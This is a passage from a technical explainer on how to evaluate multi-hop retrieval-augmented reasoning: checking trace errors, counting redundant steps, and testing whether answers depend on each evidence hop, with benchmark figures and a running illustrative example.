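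On the other datasets, the F1 of a checker that flags every trace is even harder to beat, because Search-R1 made errors in 82.6% of its 2WikiMultiHopQA traces and 93.8% of its MuSiQue traces. Such a checker would get F1 scores of 90.5 and 96.8, slightly above GraphRail's 89.1 and 96.4.

Jeon and colleagues emphasize F6, a version of F1 that gives far more weight to recall, because a missed error can mislead later searches. GraphRail had the highest F6 of the systems they tested for every agent and dataset. But flagging every Search-R1 trace would score 97.8 on HotpotQA, higher than GraphRail's 94.3, so a high F6 does not show that a checker is useful here. With the other agents, GraphRail also trades precision for recall. On HotpotQA traces from ReAct, which alternates written thoughts with search actions, GraphRail had a precision of 65.0 and a recall of 93.4, compared with 85.2 and 38.1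 for GPT-4.1 mini.

The rule for combining labels probably causes many of the false alarms. It marks the whole trace as faulty if a single claim has no matching document triple, so one extraction error can cause a false alarm. The comparison also leaves out stronger judges, such as the Gemini and GPT-5 models that Pham and colleagues tested.

GraphRail's individual labels may be more useful than its overall verdict because they identify which requirement lacks evidence. A developer can see, for example, that run 1 never found the founder. When Jeon and colleagues fed the labels back to the agents during their searches, Search-R1's exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 38.8 to between 45.8 and 46.4, depending on the size of the extraction model. But ReAct's scores fell on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to ReAct's format, in which the feedback blends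 into the retrieved text and the agent has to translate it into a fixed form of search command.

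## Redundant steps and how they are counted

A trace can be sound, pursue the right question and establish its answer, yet still contain steps that it could have done without. Such steps cost time and money, and they give the model more text that might mislead it. Researchers call them redundant, but the word covers at least four things:

- **A repeated search** looks for something the model has already found, as when run 1 retrieves passage A a second time.
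- **An irrelevant step** has no bearing on the question. Run 1's search that found the factory is one example, and run 2's retrieval of E, the history of the Orla, is another.
- **A true but unneeded step** follows on from the chain but adds nothing the answer requires. A model that has learned that Marsh was born in Norway might go on to look up the town.
- **A search for a known fact** retrieves something the model could have supplied from memory. The passage may well belong to the gold chain, as C does.

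Whether a search is needless depends on the model as well as the trace. Two models can produce identical traces even though one may need a search that the other doesn't.

### Rollout Deviation

The simplest measure compares the length of the trace with the length of the gold chain. *MC-Search* defines it as an absolute difference:

Rollout Deviation = |steps in the trace − hops in the gold chain|

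The best score is 0. Run 2 made four searches for a three-hop question, so it scores 1. Run 1 made three searches and scores 0, although it missed the founder and her birthplace, because its two surplus steps offset the two missing hops. Run 3 also scores 0 if the evaluator counts its three written steps. Run 2 then has the worst score, although it is the only run that searched for and found all the evidence.

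The absolute value also doesn't show whether a trace was too long or too short, though this can sometimes be worked out. On questions whose chain starts from an image, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average deviation of 4.0 steps, while the gold chains averaged 3.8 hops. A trace can't be short by more steps than the gold chain contains, so some of the model's traces must have been too long.

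A small deviation doesn't mean the search was good either. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash deviated by 2.9 steps and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.2, but Gemini recovered the evidence for more of the gold hops (31.5% against 27.3%) and had a higher answer F1 (44.1 against 37.8).

### Essentiality

LogicScore's Essentiality measures redundancy in what a model writes, not in how often it searches. Yan and colleagues base it on the path that Completeness looks for between the question and the gold answer:

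Essentiality = propositions on the path ÷ all propositions

If there is no path, Essentiality is 0.

Run 2 scores 1.0 if it contains only the three gold hops, because the score doesn't count searches that produce no proposition. In run 1, the path from Norway to the Orla goes through the factory, so the irrelevant proposition counts as essential. Run 1's score can fall only if the model that extracts the propositions lists the repeated statement twice, which would lower it to 2/3.

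Yan and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro an Essentiality score of 35.11% in their introduction, but this figure does not appear in their main results table. The table lists scores of 39.69% on HotpotQA, 38.98% on MuSiQue and 53.93% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which average 44.2%. The table is the better source because it gives a score for each dataset, and the MuSiQue score appears again in a later experiment.

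Average Essentiality includes a zero for every explanation without a path, and such an explanation may be missing a fact rather than containing too many. The table therefore does not show that 61% of what Gemini wrote on MuSiQue was superfluous. Dividing average Essentiality by Completeness, the share of explanations that have a path, removes these zeros. The last column below shows the result for MuSiQue.

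| Model | Completeness | Essentiality | Average share of propositions on the path, where one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 21.6 | 71% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.6 | 12.4 | 43% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 45% |
| Claude 4.5 | 63.9 | 27.1 | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2 | 39.0 | 66% |

Qwen3-1.7B has a lower Essentiality score than GPT-5.1, mostly because of missing paths from the question to the answer rather than redundant steps. When it did connect the two, it included far fewer surplus propositions than GPT-5.1. This comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-5.1, because Qwen3-1.7B probably succeeded on easier questions that needed less explanation.

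The same calculation helps explain changes in the score. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.1's Essentiality on MuSiQue from 24.2% to 27.3%, and that of the larger model Qwen3-235B from 23.2% to 35.3%. GPT-5.1's score rose only because it found more paths, since the share of propositions on the path fell from 47% to 45%. For Qwen3-235B, that share rose from 43% to 58%, so its explanations also became more concise.

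An explanation that scores 0 may still consist mostly of useful steps. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini examine MuSiQue explanations that lacked a complete path and count the propositions that made relevant, non-redundant progress. The average share was 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 50% for both GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5.

### The necessity filter in MC-Search

Gold chains can also contain redundant hops, especially when a language model writes them. *MC-Search* removes such hops with a filter called Hop-wise Attribution and Verification of Evidence (HAVE), which applies two tests.

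The first test measures how much a model's answer suffers when it loses the evidence for one hop:

Utility = answer F1 with all the evidence − answer F1 without this hop's evidence

HAVE marks a hop as redundant only if it fails both of two tests. A hop passes the first test if its utility is above a threshold. It passes the second if an entity in its intermediate answer appears in a later sub-question.

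The Orla question shows why the second test is needed. Suppose the filter uses the model from run 3, which answers "Norway" when it has A, B and C. If it can't answer correctly without C, C has a utility of 1. But it still answers correctly when either A or B is removed, so each has a utility of 0. The first test alone would therefore mark two of the three gold hops as redundant, leaving only the sub-question about where Ida Marsh was born, which nobody would know to ask without first learning who she was.

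The second test keeps both hops because each answer appears in the next sub-question. Velden Works, the answer to the first, appears in "Who founded Velden Works?", and Ida Marsh, the answer to that, appears in the one after. The first test measures whether a passage helps a model that already has all the others, but a model that is still searching needs A to determine what to look for next. In the benchmark's example, a model has to recognize Christ Church Cathedral in a photograph before it can look up a fact about the building. The photograph adds little once the model has the text about the cathedral, but the model needed it to find that text.

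The second test is lenient because it only matches names. The first hop of the Bentley Mulsanne question would pass even if it contributed nothing, because its intermediate answer and the later sub-questions all name the car. A repeated hop can pass in the same way. If a chain retrieved A twice before B, both copies would mention Velden Works just before the sub-question about its founder.

The filter can also discard a necessary hop. If the filtering model has memorized where Marsh was born, deleting C won't change its answer. No later sub-question mentions Norway, so HAVE would mark the final hop as redundant.

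Using several models reduces this risk. In the first pass, Qwen2.5-VL-7B discarded every chain with more than two redundant hops, which left about 4,800 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then shortened and checked the remaining chains, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran HAVE again. Gemini 2.5 Pro later rated the finished chains from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The necessity of the steps had the lowest average, at 4.70.

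### Labels for individual steps

A ratio or a difference in length can't tell a developer what kind of redundancy occurred. Four of the labels that Kwon and colleagues' checker gives to steps concern wasted ones:

| Label | Definition | Example from the Orla question |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Repeats an entity or relation from an earlier step | Writing "Velden Works makes the Orla" twice |
| Off-topic | Follows facts that are disconnected from the path to the answer | Describing the history of another bicycle |
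| Overthinking | Continues to extract or derive facts after reaching the answer | Looking for the town where Marsh was born |
| Inefficiency | Neither extracts a fact nor connects two facts | Writing "The founder is worth considering" |

In one of their training examples, the question is whether the directors of *The Raft of the Dead* and *The World Gone Mad* come from the same country. The first four steps of the trace correctly establish that one is German and the other American. The fifth step only repeats that the first director is from Germany. The correct label for this step is Redundancy, and the accompanying advice is to compare the two countries, which the fifth step should have done.

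The factory step in Run 1 is harder to classify. It is unrelated to the founder's birthplace, but it is connected to Velden Works, which is on the path to the answer. A checker that applied the definition of Off-topic literally might not mark it as Off-topic.

Wasted steps and other structural faults made up 64.1% of the errors that the checker detected. This may overstate how common they are, because the checker looks for them first and gives each step only one label. A step that is both off-topic and unsupported would count only as off-topic. The labels for structural faults were still useful. When Kwon and colleagues trained the checker without them, the average accuracy of the three models it assisted fell by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points.

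### Searches for facts the model knows

To find out whether a model already knew something, an evaluator can ask it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, test each search in three steps:

1. They give the search query to the same model as a standalone question, without any retrieved text.
2. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, compares the answer with the conclusion the model drew after searching.
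3. If the two mean the same thing, the search counts as an "over-search".

The over-search rate is the share of searches that meet this definition. Wu and colleagues also define an under-search rate for steps in which the model did not search. It is the share of these steps in which GPT-5 mini detects a factual or logical error.

Needless searches were much rarer than mistaken decisions not to search. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained only for correct answers and formatting had an average over-search rate of 5.2% across seven datasets, and an under-search rate of 43.3%. Its over-search rate was 7.4% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA but only 0.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so needless searching was a small problem on at least one multi-hop dataset. Adding Wu and colleagues' special reward to the 7B model lowered its average over-search rate from 5.2% to 2.3%. They emphasize a larger fall, from more than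 27% to 2.3%, but the higher figure comes from models in earlier work.

The test doesn't detect the other kinds of redundancy. Suppose the training data for the model in run 1 didn't mention Velden Works. The model can't name the maker of the Orla without the retrieved text, so neither its first search for A nor its second counts as an over-search. The search that found the factory doesn't count either, so run 1 has an over-search rate of 0.

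Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) raise a different objection in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*. A model may reach the right conclusion without searching because it guessed well. If a model guesses that Marsh was born in Norway, its answer matches the conclusion from passage C, so the test would count that search as needless even though it replaced a guess with evidence.

Sun and colleagues instead estimate how much a search improves the reliability of the next conclusion. They have the model write several conclusions with the retrieved passages and several without them, keeping the query and the earlier steps the same. They then calculate:

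Value of the search = estimated reliability with the passages − estimated reliability without them

The estimates come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. In 50,000 earlier cases, with 32 sampled conclusions each, higher probabilities generally went with higher accuracy. A search can therefore have a positive value even if it doesn't change the conclusion.

This solves the problem of lucky guesses, but a misleading passage can also make a model more confident, and the search that found it would then get a higher score. Sun and colleagues fitted the relationship between probability and accuracy on conclusions written without the retrieved passages, so it may not hold as well for conclusions written with them.

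The table shows which kinds of redundancy each measure counts, along with precision against the gold evidence.

| Measure | Repeated search | Irrelevant step | True but unneeded step | Search for a known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-evidence precision | No | Yes | Yes, if its passage is outside the gold set | No, if its passage is in the gold set |
| Rollout Deviation | Only through the total length | Only through the total length | Only through the total length | No, if it matches a gold hop |
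| Essentiality | Only if the repetition becomes a separate proposition | Yes, unless it links the question to the answer | Yes, if the model writes it down | No |
| HAVE | Unless a later sub-question uses its entity | Unless its removal changes the answer or a later sub-question uses its entity | Unless a later sub-question uses its entity | Unless a later sub-question uses its entity |
| Step labels | Redundancy | Usually Off-topic | Overthinking, if the answer has been reached | No |
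| Over-search test | No | No | No | Yes |

### Whether fewer steps are better

Most of these measures treat a surplus step as a fault, but the results from *MC-Search* don't support a simple preference for short traces. *MC-Search* compares the length of each trace with how much retrieval improved the model's answer F1. Traces more than two steps shorter than the gold chain did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model InternVL3.5-8B gained the most from retrieval when they took one or two extra steps. All the models did much worse with four or more extra steps. The drop was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro and largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini.

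The early benefit most likely comes from recovering from failed searches. With one result per search, a poor query could make the model miss a hop unless it tried again. A further test supports this explanation: when Gemini 2.5 Flash received three or five results per search, its best traces tended to be one or two steps shorter than the gold chain, and very long traces did even more harm. The model needed fewer searches when each one was more likely to find the evidence. The best number of steps therefore depends on the search tool as well as the question, and the length of the gold chain is only a rough guide to it.

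Difficult questions may account for part of the drop after four extra steps, as with the step counts from You and colleagues, because they lead a model to search longer and also to answer wrongly. Difficulty can't easily explain why one or two extra steps help, since it should make those traces look worse too.

The benchmark's tests with a fixed number of searches avoid this problem. On questions whose chain starts from an image, a second search raised GPT-4o mini's F1 from 29.4 to 35.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 8.3 to 21.7. Even two searches are usually too few for chains of this length. Surplus steps may also lower scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.3 with one search and 39.6 with two, but only 26.3 when the number of searches was not fixed, the setting in which it took so many surplus steps. Those steps may not account for the whole loss, because the fixed and free versions also differed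 in other ways, such as how the model received the evidence.

Extra steps can also serve as checks. A model that has found the founder in passage B might look for a second source and retrieve F, the newspaper profile that also names Ida Marsh. This search changes nothing and looks redundant if B is right, but it could prevent a wrong answer if B is wrong or refers to a different firm. There is no way for the model to tell in advance which is the case.

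How much a check helps depends on the checker. When Kwon and colleagues had five models review each of their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, and four of the five models did worse. With the separately trained checker, the average rose to 85.6%. Raising the limit on trace length from 10 steps to 13 made little difference, increasing accuracy from 84.4% to 84.7%. The checks compared steps with passages the model already had, so these results are only indirect evidence about the value of searching for a second source.

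Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that a good search policy removes steps from some questions and adds them to others. They trained a model using their reliability scores and compared it with one trained with Wu and colleagues' method. The new model made 20.9% fewer searches on single-hop questions and 6.6% more on multi-hop questions, and its average accuracy was higher (69.3% against 67.2%).

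The extra searches may not have caused the improvement, however. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where searches increased by 9.2%, and by 3.7 points on HotpotQA, where searches increased by 1.6%. The older method's accuracy figures are also identical to those Wu and colleagues published, whereas the search counts come from a new implementation, so the two sets of figures may describe different models.

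The case against extra steps is stronger when they only repeat text the model already has. In *REFACT*, Jin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models to restate facts from a long document only when their reasoning needed them. On five question-answering datasets, including the three main multi-hop ones, Qwen3-4B's average output fell from 969 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 401, while its answer F1 rose from 53.0 to 55.3. For the larger Qwen3-8B, output fell from 1,177 tokens to 677 and F1 rose from 56.0 to 58.4.

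Brevity alone doesn't explain these gains. LongFaith, another training method, shortened Qwen3-4B's output almost as much, to 441 tokens, but lowered its F1 to 51.2. One difference is that Jin and colleagues also rewarded a model when another model could answer the question from the restated facts alone. This taught their models to keep the facts needed for the answer, which a length limit would not have done.

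## Whether the answer depends on each hop

Run 3 does well on almost every measure so far, but its model still answers "Norway" when an evaluator deletes passage A or passage B. The evaluator can't see this from the trace, because a model that needed all three passages could have written the same text. To distinguish the two cases, the evaluator has to change the evidence or the trace and rerun the model.

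### The DiRe probe

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) introduced an early test of this kind. The test detects "disconnected reasoning", in which a model examines parts of the evidence separately and never uses what it finds in one part to select or interpret another. One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. The model should find the year, 1947, then look for a country that became independent that year. But only one passage mentions a country gaining independence at a stated time, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started.

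The DiRe probe checks whether a model can succeed in this way:

1. Divide the gold evidence F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂.
2. Run the model on the full context without F₂, and again on the full context without F₁. The distractors stay in place.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model gave with more confidence.

A model meets the DiRe condition on a question if this procedure gives the correct answer for at least one division of F. When the task is to pick out supporting facts, the probe combines the two selections instead of choosing between them.

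A set of *k* gold passages has 2^(k−1) − 1 possible divisions, so the Orla question has three. One of them separates A from B and C. Run 3's model answers "Norway" when it has B and C without A. When it has only A and the filler text, no passage names a country, so it is probably less confident in its answer. The probe keeps "Norway" and counts the question as one the model can answer by disconnected reasoning.

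For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of a model's ordinary score and its probe score. The average of these is how much of the ordinary score disconnected reasoning could produce, and they credit the rest to joining facts. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by this calculation only 17.5 of those points came from joining facts. The much simpler HotpotQA baseline earned roughly as many points from joining facts. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points overall, but by only 3 points on the part credited to joining facts.

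Two checks make these results more credible. As expected, a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time scored almost the same on the probe as on the ordinary questions. Training the models briefly on 1% or 5% of the altered questions also changed the results little, so the models' unfamiliarity with these questions probably doesn't explain the results.

Still, the probe measures what a model can do with separate parts of the evidence. A model might join the facts when it has all of them and guess when it doesn't. The 17.5 points are therefore best read as a low estimate of how much XLNet joined facts.

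Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, later ran the probe on four models, including two that use graph networks designed to connect facts across paragraphs. Ordinary answer F1 exceeded the probe score by 25.9 to 27.2 points for each model. On this measure, the graph networks beat the plain language models BERT and XLNet by at most about a point.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

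The DiRe probe needs a confidence score for each answer, which many current models don't provide. Tao and colleagues use a simpler test, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), which removes the evidence for one hop at a time. *MC-Search* uses similar deletions to filter the hops of a dataset, whereas BNR measures how a model behaves on a finished one. For each question that a model answers correctly with the full context:

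Question score = hops whose removal makes the model lose the correct answer ÷ hops tested

BNR is the average of these scores, so a four-hop question counts no more than a two-hop one.

Suppose run 3's model gives a wrong answer when the evaluator deletes passage C. The model then loses the answer for one of three hops, so the question contributes 1/3 to its BNR. A model that remembered Marsh's birthplace would probably answer "Norway" without C too and score 0, so a score of 1/3 suggests the model picked the only country in the text. Run 2 doesn't count towards BNR because its answer is wrong. Run 1's search never found B or C, so an evaluator would have to supply all three passages and ask the question again.

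A model might also fail after a deletion just because the text has changed, so Tao and colleagues delete a similar amount of background text as a control. The table shows average results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The last two benchmarks add false chains that lead to wrong answers.

| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background removed | Accuracy, one hop removed |
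|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Removing background text had almost no effect on the three standard benchmarks, so the losses after removing a hop are mostly due to the missing evidence. But the models kept their correct answers after nearly three quarters of the hop deletions on MuSiQue and about five sixths on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

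The three standard benchmarks are not fully comparable. On MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues deleted a whole gold paragraph. On the other two, they deleted only the marked sentences from one article, and the rest of the article may contain the same fact. 2WikiMultiHopQA also has many yes-or-no questions, so guessing raises the number of answers that survive the deletion.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have a higher BNR. Models were far less accurate on FalseCoTQA than on Plausible Distractors, yet their correct answers on FalseCoTQA depended slightly less on the gold hops.

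### Rebuilding MuSiQue so that each hop matters

Tao and colleagues then rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions and their contexts to block the ways around the gold chain. They made three changes:

- **Fictional names.** New names replace the entities in the question, the gold facts and the answer, so a model can't recall the answer from training.
- **Split facts.** Some facts become two statements that a model has to combine. Instead of saying which museum displays a manuscript, the text says that the manuscript is entry E7 in a catalogue, and that the museum displays entry E7.
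- **Competing paths.** For each hop, the text contains a similar relation that doesn't fit the question, followed by all the facts needed to reach a different answer.

In the Orla example, a competing path might add the facts that Jan Holt bought Velden Works and was born in Chile. A model could then no longer answer by picking the only country in the text. It would need passage B to identify Marsh as the founder.

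Language models wrote the new text, and automatic checks removed faulty paths and questions. Tao and colleagues didn't use the deletion results to choose questions, so they didn't raise BNR by selecting favorable cases. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions.

On the rebuilt questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full context fell from between 86% and 89% to between 68.5% and 83.5%, but this doesn't explain the rise, because BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points when Tao and colleagues compared only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. When background text was removed, the models lost 7% to 10% of their correct answers on the rebuilt questions and 2% to 3% on the originals. Rebuilding the questions therefore made the models somewhat more sensitive to deletions in general and far more sensitive to losing a gold hop.

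A separate test on 73 questions shows how much each change contributed:

| Version | Average BNR |
|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 23.3 |
| Rewritten gold chain only | 57.9 |
| Rewritten chain with one type of competing path | 85.2 or 86.8 |
| Rewritten chain with both types | 91.3 |

The rewritten chain uses fictional names and also splits facts, so the rise from 23.3% to 57.9% doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. In this version, models still kept about 42% of their answers after deletions. They couldn't have memorized invented answers, so they must have used other text or guessed.

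Competing paths also change the effect of deleting a passage. If an evaluator removes passage B from the rebuilt Orla text, the model loses the link to Norway but still has a path to Chile, so it may answer "Chile" even if it would have guessed "Norway" in a text without the competing path. Here, BNR measures whether a model needs each passage to choose between plausible paths. This is a reasonable test of multi-hop reasoning, but more demanding than deleting a passage from ordinary text.

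### Answers with and without retrieval

An evaluator can also run a closed-book test, withholding all the passages to see how the model's answers change. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, ran one with Qwen3-8B on 200 HotpotQA questions. The model answered 58% correctly with five retrieved passages and 22% without any, so retrieval helped but wasn't required for every question.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, show how closed-book scores change as models train on newer data. They put film and sports questions from early 2024 to three Qwen models without any documents:

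| Model | End of training data | Film questions | Sports questions | Sports questions on fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-2024 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 27.4 |

Better general ability may explain part of the improvement. But the newest model has less than half as many parameters as the others, and its score rose most steeply on questions about fast-changing facts. This suggests that the newer training data contained many of the answers. A multi-hop benchmark can therefore become easier even if models get no better at combining evidence.

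Lin and colleagues built a benchmark from scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. Reasoning step by step without documents, Qwen2.5-72B still answered 35.3% of the questions about AI papers. With retrieved text, it answered 50.4%.

These averages combine question types with very different results. On regular multi-hop questions, retrieval raised accuracy from 25.9% to 41.8%. On counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change under a different condition, it lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 48.5%. Apparently, the model could answer most counterfactual questions by general reasoning, and the retrieved text interfered with this. A correct closed-book answer therefore doesn't prove that the model had memorized it.

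A closed-book test also removes every passage at once. A model that knows who founded Velden Works but not where she was born will fail it, although it could answer with passage C alone. Removing one hop at a time would detect this partial knowledge.

### Editing the facts in the passages

Closed-book tests show what a model can answer without the text, but a model that already knows a fact may still take it from the text when given one. An evaluator can find out which source the model follows by giving it a text that contradicts what it knows.

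Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, have a model answer a question with citations, then choose a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace this number throughout the passages and ask again. They conclude that the model used the passages if it gives the new number, and that it relied on memory if it repeats the old one. In one example, they changed a year to 1952 in passages about *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model still gave the film's real date, 1977, and cited three passages.

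In the Orla example, the evaluator could change "Norway" to "Denmark" in passage C. If run 3's model then answered "Denmark", it would have used C. This wouldn't show that it needed A or B, because a model that always picks the only country in the text would also answer "Denmark". To test B, the evaluator would have to name a different founder there and add that person's country of birth. A model that followed the chain would then change its answer.

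Abbas and colleagues tested six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest. In the four largest models tested, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, so a citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from.

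The rates depend on how evaluators edit the text. At first, Abbas and colleagues left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the original value there. After they corrected this, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. Models are also more likely to reject a date when the change is larger. The same model's rate was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the rate for small changes better estimates how often a model ignores believable evidence.

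Some models openly use both the passage and memory. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value along with the value from memory and a warning that the passage seemed wrong. The test counts such answers as coming from the text because they report the altered value, but this ignores the value from memory and the warning, which are the most useful part of the response.

Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the passages even when it could answer from memory. It could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of these cases. Removing every question that a model can answer closed-book would therefore discard many questions on which it does rely on the text.

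### Altering citations and written steps

Wallat and colleagues got their much higher figure of 57% for Command R+ by adding out-of-place phrases to documents. That test detects citations that a model attaches by matching words, whereas changing a number detects answers taken from memory. A model could read the right passage and cite the wrong one, or answer from memory and cite a passage that happens to agree.

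Wallat and colleagues suggest two general conditions for a faithful citation. First, changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the model's statement or how the model arrives at it. Second, if adding irrelevant documents leaves the answer the same, the citations should stay the same too. Their experiment tests the second condition. It assumes that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and they acknowledge that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

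*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) takes that approach with Llama-3.1-8B. It looks for the internal components that control whether the model adds a citation and tests whether changing them can produce or suppress one. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the model generates citations in parallel with the answer and relies on shallow cues. This would explain how a correct citation can appear beside an answer that the cited document didn't influence, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

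An evaluator can also alter the written reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a statement that contradicts it, has the agent continue from that point, and compares the new answer with the original. If the answer changes, it depended on that step. An evaluator could apply this test to run 2, which BNR leaves out, by changing "Marsh was born in Norway" to "Marsh was born in Chile" and checking whether the model still answers "Sweden". If it does, the written birthplace probably had no influence on the answer.

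An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the model still has access to the evidence. Suppose the evaluator changes run 3's second step to say that Jan Holt founded Velden Works. A model whose answer doesn't depend on its written steps will still answer "Norway", but so will a model that uses those steps and corrects the altered one from passage B. The steps generated after the change can help distinguish the two cases, since they may include the correction. Removing passage B as well would prevent the correction, but then either the altered step or the missing passage could cause a change in the answer.

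### Why an answer can survive a deletion

BNR counts every answer that survives the deletion of a hop as evidence that the model didn't need that hop. That is true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't always mean that the model took a shortcut.

**Two sufficient sources.** Suppose the context contains both B and the newspaper profile F. Deleting either one doesn't change the answer because the other still names Marsh as the founder. The answer is overdetermined, meaning more than one set of evidence is enough to produce it. The model may need the fact about the founder even though neither passage is necessary on its own.

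Jain and Vedam tested whether the answer depended on each passage in 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two gold passages. Removing one gold passage lowered answer F1 by about 0.2 on average, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. In seven questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone left the answer unchanged, but removing both made the model fail. For one question about a book series, the evidence included articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*, and either was enough to identify the series.

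BNR would give these seven questions a score of 0. An evaluator can avoid this by deleting every passage that states the same fact. Deleting both gold passages of a two-hop question, however, removes the entire chain, so it shows that the model needed at least one passage but not that it combined them.

**Facts the model already knows.** One question in MuSiQue is which currency people use where Billy Giles died. A model might read that he died in Belfast and already know that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that Northern Ireland uses the pound. Deleting the other two passages won't change its answer, so its score is 1/3, the same as run 3's. But this model went through every hop, while run 3's model may have just picked the only country in the text.

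Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their probe unfairly penalizes models for using facts they already know. They suggest also asking the model whether the context contains enough evidence. In their stricter version of HotpotQA, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly when given all the evidence and recognizes when a gold paragraph is missing. Even a version of XLNet trained on the corresponding probe could get only 40.7 F1 by disconnected reasoning, compared with 59.8 on the original task. The stricter test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that knows the missing fact might reasonably say that the context is sufficient.

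Whether using outside knowledge is a fault depends on the application. A system that answers questions about a company's contracts should rely on the contracts, even if the model remembers a similar clause. For a general question about currencies, there is little reason to require a document for every fact.

**Unusual inputs.** A deletion can also make dependence look stronger than it is. The control that removes background text accounts for the amount of missing text, but it leaves the question answerable, and removing a gold passage may not. A cautious model may then reply that it doesn't know, which will give it a higher BNR than a model with the same knowledge that guesses correctly.

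The instructions may affect this behavior. Jain and Vedam told models to use only the supplied context, and removing one passage lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 58.5% to 28.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 69% to 48% for GPT-5.2. These losses are much larger than Tao and colleagues' BNR of 16.6% on the same dataset would suggest. Tao and colleagues asked only for an answer, which left models less room to say that evidence was missing. But Jain and Vedam also removed whole passages, preferring gold passages that the model said it had used, so the instructions are only one possible reason for the difference.

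Deletion can be misleading even when an evaluator measures changes in probability instead of lost answers. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such changes could separate remembered claims from claims based on the text. Given one claim of each kind, a method that removed single passages ranked the two correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. They suggest that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer, whereas changing a fact makes the model choose between two answers.

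### What the rate says about models and benchmarks

BNR is measured for a particular model on a particular benchmark, but most of the variation so far comes from the benchmarks. Tao and colleagues tested three models, whose BNRs differed by less than five points on each of the standard datasets. When the researchers rewrote MuSiQue, every model's BNR rose by more than 65 points. Since these were the same models, their low BNRs on the original questions can't mean that they were unable to use all the hops.

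When a benchmark has a low BNR, accuracy on it is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning. FRAMES, a set of questions linked to Wikipedia articles, is an extreme case. The three models answered about 98% of 81 FRAMES questions correctly, but their BNR was only 7% to 8%. A model had inferred the hops, so some may never have been necessary. After Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions, BNR rose to about 89%.

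A high BNR makes accuracy more informative. Tao and colleagues also wrote 216 questions with invented chains hidden in long documents. The three models' BNR on these questions was at least 96.5%. In a multiple-choice format, 16 models scored between 35.2% and 94.4% on them, compared with 58.3% to 72.2% on the source questions from LongBench v2. The new questions test different material, so stronger dependence on the evidence isn't the only reason for the wider range. The results do show that a benchmark can require every hop without being too hard for the best models.

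For an individual model, BNR is harder to interpret. A model that knows more will often still answer correctly after more of the deletions, so it can have a lower rate. Each model's rate also covers only the questions it answered correctly, which may be easier for one model than for another. A fair comparison should use the same instructions for both models and only questions that both answered correctly. It should also include a closed-book test to identify answers that either model could give without the passages.

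## Where chain measures and answer accuracy disagree

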